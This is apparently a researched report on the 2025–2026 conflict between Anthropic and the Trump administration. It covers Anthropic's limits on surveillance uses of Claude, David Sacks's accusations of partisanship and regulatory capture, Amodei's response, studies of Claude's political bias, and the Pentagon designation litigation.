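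On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. At the start of December 2026, one designation had been struck down and the other was still in force.

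#### How it differed from the 2025 dispute

A ban on domestic surveillance restricts the law enforcement agencies in the Semafor story more than it restricts the Pentagon. Investigating people inside the United States is central to the FBI's work, while the law limits the military's role in domestic policing.

In 2025, contractors wanted an exception to Anthropic's usage policy. The Pentagon's contract already had looser terms, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and the Pentagon wanted to remove the remaining limits.

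Those limits were also much narrower than the ones that frustrated the contractors. By 2026 the only surveillance Anthropic insisted on banning was mass surveillance of Americans, whereas its general policy prohibited tracking even one person without consent. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, its two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. If the officials' account was accurate, the general policy probably did slow adoption by law enforcement in 2025.

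The Pentagon's approach could still extend to those agencies. Tillipman reported in March 2026 that GSA had proposed an "any lawful" use requirement for civilian purchases. Its draft clause would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of a contractor's "discretionary policies." To sell Claude to the FBI or ICE under that clause, Anthropic would have to drop the kind of restriction the officials complained about.

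## Whether Anthropic was politically biased

Trump officials and their allies made three accusations of political bias against Anthropic in 2025. The officials who spoke to Semafor suspected Anthropic of selective enforcement, or applying the same rule differently to comparable customers for political reasons. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as the White House's "AI and crypto czar," accused the company itself of partisanship. Anthropic also faced claims of model bias, a political slant in what Claude writes.

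Any one of these could be true without the others. A company staffed mostly by Democrats could apply its rules evenly, and a company could sell to every police force in the country and still have a model that leans left.

### Selective enforcement

The clearest proof of political bias would be two similar requests, with similar safeguards, that Anthropic answered differently for no apparent reason except politics. One example would be letting an FBI contractor search phone records under President Biden but refusing the same search under Trump. Another would be refusing to help ICE track people while helping the police in a Democratic-run city do so. A refusal alone proves little, because Anthropic might have refused anyone who made the same request.

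The officials gave no example of Anthropic treating two similar customers differently. Albergotti reported that they "worried" about selective enforcement, but the example in his article is that Anthropic limited the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE because all three conduct surveillance, which is the same rule applied to each agency. The officials were also angry that Anthropic would not make an exception for the contractors, but that refusal is consistent with even enforcement unless other customers were getting exceptions.

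Anthropic gave selected agencies exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis, and the Pentagon's contract had looser terms than the general policy. But those customers also worked for the Trump administration. Anthropic introduced Claude Gov and signed its Pentagon agreement in the summer of 2025, which would be strange for a company trying to withhold its technology from Trump. Anthropic may still have been willing to help Trump's military but disliked his immigration policy. Testing this would require comparing its answers to ICE contractors with its answers to contractors doing less controversial police work.

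The rule's age also counts against the charge. Anthropic banned most police work in September 2023, sixteen months before Trump returned to office, and Albergotti described the position as long-standing. However, a company can change how it enforces an old rule. Anthropic may already have been interpreting its rule loosely for analytical police work, and it could have been more lenient with some customers than with others.

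The best argument for the officials' side is that Anthropic decides which exceptions to grant. The company does not publish the contracts that contain them, so a contractor it refuses cannot know whether a competitor got better terms. Anthropic could therefore enforce its limits selectively, and this would be hard to detect, but that isn't evidence that it did.

The missing evidence is fairly ordinary paperwork:

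- the contractors' requests and Anthropic's replies
- any similar requests that Anthropic received before January 2025
- any exceptions it granted for police work, including to state and local forces

Anthropic and the contractors hold most of these records, and either could have released examples with the names removed. Without such examples, the charge is only a suspicion, and what is known about the rule's history and Anthropic's other government work makes it less likely to be true.

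### Sacks's accusations

The public attacks began in October 2025, about a month after Semafor's story, in response to an essay about AI risk. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" on October 13. He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature," wrote that he was "deeply afraid," and urged AI companies to listen to the public's concerns.

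Sacks responded on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture usually means an industry has gained control of its regulator, but Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening people into supporting rules that would hurt smaller companies. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

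On October 15 a Bloomberg column, Lee (2025), *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, linked the post to a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks answered on October 16 with a longer post. He denied targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for all branches of government. It was Anthropic, he wrote, that had chosen to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration." Newsio (2025), in a repost of a CNBC article, gave his main grievances:

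- Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" during the 2024 election, in which he publicly supported Kamala Harris.
- Anthropic had hired senior Biden officials to lead its government relations team.
- It had published op-eds against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws and against parts of the administration's Middle East and chip export policies.
- Clark's essay was the kind of "fear-mongering" that, in Sacks's view, held back innovation.

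The argument became more openly partisan on October 20, when Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys." His venture capital firm had invested in the company, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks replied that the real issue was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

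Sacks accused Anthropic of using regulation to gain a commercial advantage and of serving the political left. These accusations do not fit together very well, because a company interested only in favorable rules would have had good reason to court the party in power, as most of its rivals did. Albergotti (2025), the reporter who broke the September story, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere, and wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it."

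### How Amodei answered

Amodei published his reply on October 21. It does not name Sacks, but it answers most of his complaints.

#### Hiring and political views

Officials had been complaining about Anthropic's staff since the spring. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a White House meeting where they criticized the company for hiring Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had both worked for Biden. Ben Buchanan, another former Biden official, advised Anthropic. He had helped design Biden's limits on chip exports and opposed Trump's deal to let Gulf states import large numbers of advanced chips.

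In his reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic hired both Republicans and Democrats, as every major AI company did, and that its advisory council included senior former Trump officials. Some evidence supports this. Albergotti had named two members of the policy staff who previously worked for Republicans. Varnham O'Regan wrote in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that in June 2025, after a search lasting months, Anthropic was also close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. That choice marked a shift after the earlier Biden hires, so the pattern the officials saw was real.

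Amodei did not mention the "feudal warlord" remark or his support for Harris. These are the clearest signs of partisanship in the dispute, and they were hard for him to rebut. They show how he viewed Trump in 2024, but not that Anthropic treated customers according to their politics.

#### The moratorium on state laws

In 2025 the White House supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main budget legislation. The White House argued that fifty different sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Anthropic called the proposal "too blunt" and lobbied members of Congress against it.

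Amodei replied that Anthropic had disagreed with one provision of a large bill. He objected that the provision would have blocked states from acting but set no federal standard. He also pointed out that the Senate had removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The vote is strong evidence that opposing the moratorium wasn't partisan, since nearly every Republican senator voted against it. The count may overstate how many of them opposed the idea from the start, because senators often abandon a proposal once it is clearly going to fail. Officials could still resent Anthropic for lobbying against one of their priorities, but that is a complaint about policy rather than partisanship.

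#### California's SB 53

On September 8, 2025, about a week before Semafor's story, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that has since become law. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Nolan reported that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back the bill.

Amodei wrote that he still preferred a federal standard but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He replied to the claim that Anthropic wanted to harm startups by saying that it had proposed an early version of the exemption and that tens of thousands of startups were its customers. Others had argued that state rules would help China overtake the United States. Amodei thought selling China advanced chips was the greater danger, and he cited Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who agreed.

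The exemption makes SB 53 hard to see as a plan to crush small companies. Anthropic also does not seem "principally responsible" for state regulation. By Albergotti's count, legislators had already proposed about 600 AI bills in 2024, and around 100 became law. In *AI #138 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi could recall only one state bill that Anthropic had ever endorsed outright, SB 53. According to the same post, Sacks himself had praised that bill a week earlier as a possible model for a national law.

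Still, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the bill. When it endorsed SB 53, it warned that without such a law AI companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete." Anthropic already publishes its safety protocols, so it benefits when its competitors have to do the same. But the bill burdens OpenAI, Google and other large developers, whereas Sacks complained about damage to startups.

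#### Cooperation with the administration

The rest of the policy section of Amodei's statement lists ways Anthropic had worked with the administration. The company had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and joined a White House pledge on AI in health care, and one of its executives had attended a meeting of the White House's AI education task force. Amodei had also gone to an energy summit in Pennsylvania, where he talked with Trump about American leadership in AI. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government nuclear weapons lab, was using Claude.

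These examples make it hard to call Anthropic a general opponent of the administration. The two sides still disagreed over state laws and chip exports, and Amodei did not offer to change his position on either. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) concluded that the company was keeping the positions it had always held, while the public argument forced it to do damage control.

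### Model bias

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order on what the administration called "woke AI." It barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas." If officials had decided that Claude leaned left, Anthropic could have lost government customers regardless of what its usage policy allowed.

Sacks's phrase "Woke AI" sounds like an accusation about Claude's answers, but in context he was talking about state regulation. Amodei nevertheless responded to unnamed critics who said that Anthropic's models were "uniquely politically biased." He cited two outside studies:

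- **Manhattan Institute, January 2025.** This conservative think tank found Claude Sonnet 3.5, then Anthropic's main model, less politically biased than models from most other major providers.
- **Stanford, May 2025.** Researchers at the university studied how biased users perceived AI models to be. Users rated many models from other companies as more biased than Anthropic's.

The Manhattan Institute's finding is more persuasive because a conservative organization had little reason to flatter Anthropic. However, it concerned a model that Anthropic had replaced by October, and a model can be less biased than most of its competitors and still lean left. The Stanford study measured perceptions, which depend partly on the users' own politics. Amodei claimed only that it gave "no reason to single out Anthropic." Both studies are evidence against the claim that Claude is "uniquely" biased, but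 neither establishes that it is neutral.

Amodei admitted that no company's model is balanced in every reply. He added that anyone could make a model look slanted by picking out particular answers. That is true, so a few embarrassing or balanced answers would not be good evidence of whether Claude is biased.

#### Anthropic's own test

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published an automated test of "political even-handedness." The idea is that a model should treat competing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic ran the test on its own model and on four competitors. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reported these scores:

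| Model | Company | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 66% |

Claude also rarely refused to discuss political arguments. This matters because a model could otherwise appear neutral by declining to answer.

Anthropic had an interest in the result. It designed the test, ran it, and had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. It had also rewritten Claude's standing instructions to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. In them, it asked Claude to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test," which means explaining a view well enough that its supporters would accept the explanation as their own. A model trained this way would probably do well on a test of even-handedness.

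Anthropic designed the test, but Claude did not come first, and Anthropic released the method for others to use. The results suggest that Claude was about as even-handed as Gemini and Grok by Anthropic's definition. They don't rule out a subtler bias, since a model could describe two positions with equal care and still leave out a third.

None of this is very relevant to the surveillance dispute, because Anthropic's policy would prohibit a contractor from tracking people with Claude even if the model were perfectly neutral.

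### Did the surveillance limits cause the attacks?

The two officials told Semafor in September that Anthropic's refusals had deepened hostility to the company within the administration. But the hostility began earlier. By May 2025, officials had complained at a White House meeting about Anthropic's lobbying and hiring. They were also irritated by Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

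The surveillance limits did not come up in the public argument in October. Newsio's list of grievances from Sacks's longest post does not include them, and his other widely quoted posts were about regulation and fear-mongering. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI who joined the criticism that week, accused AI safety groups of trying to impose national rules through California. Amodei's reply did not mention surveillance either. Perhaps neither side wanted to raise it. Officials would have had to complain publicly that a company refused to help monitor Americans, and Amodei was trying to show how much he and the administration agreed on.

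It was journalists who connected the two stories. In September, Gizmodo presented the law enforcement limits and the endorsement of SB 53 as part of one effort by Anthropic to look like the AI industry's "Good Guy". The next month, Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* described Sacks's attack and then the refusals Semafor had reported, but didn't claim that Sacks had mentioned them. The Philadelphia Inquirer also discussed the two stories together in its 2026 account of the Pentagon dispute.

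In November 2025, Roytburg went further and named the limits as one reason Anthropic faced more attacks than its competitors, along with its warnings about AI safety and its Democratic-leaning investors. This is plausible, given what the officials had told Semafor, but she does not cite an official who said so. The limits probably made an existing quarrel worse. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium better explains how the quarrel started, because officials were already angry about that in May.
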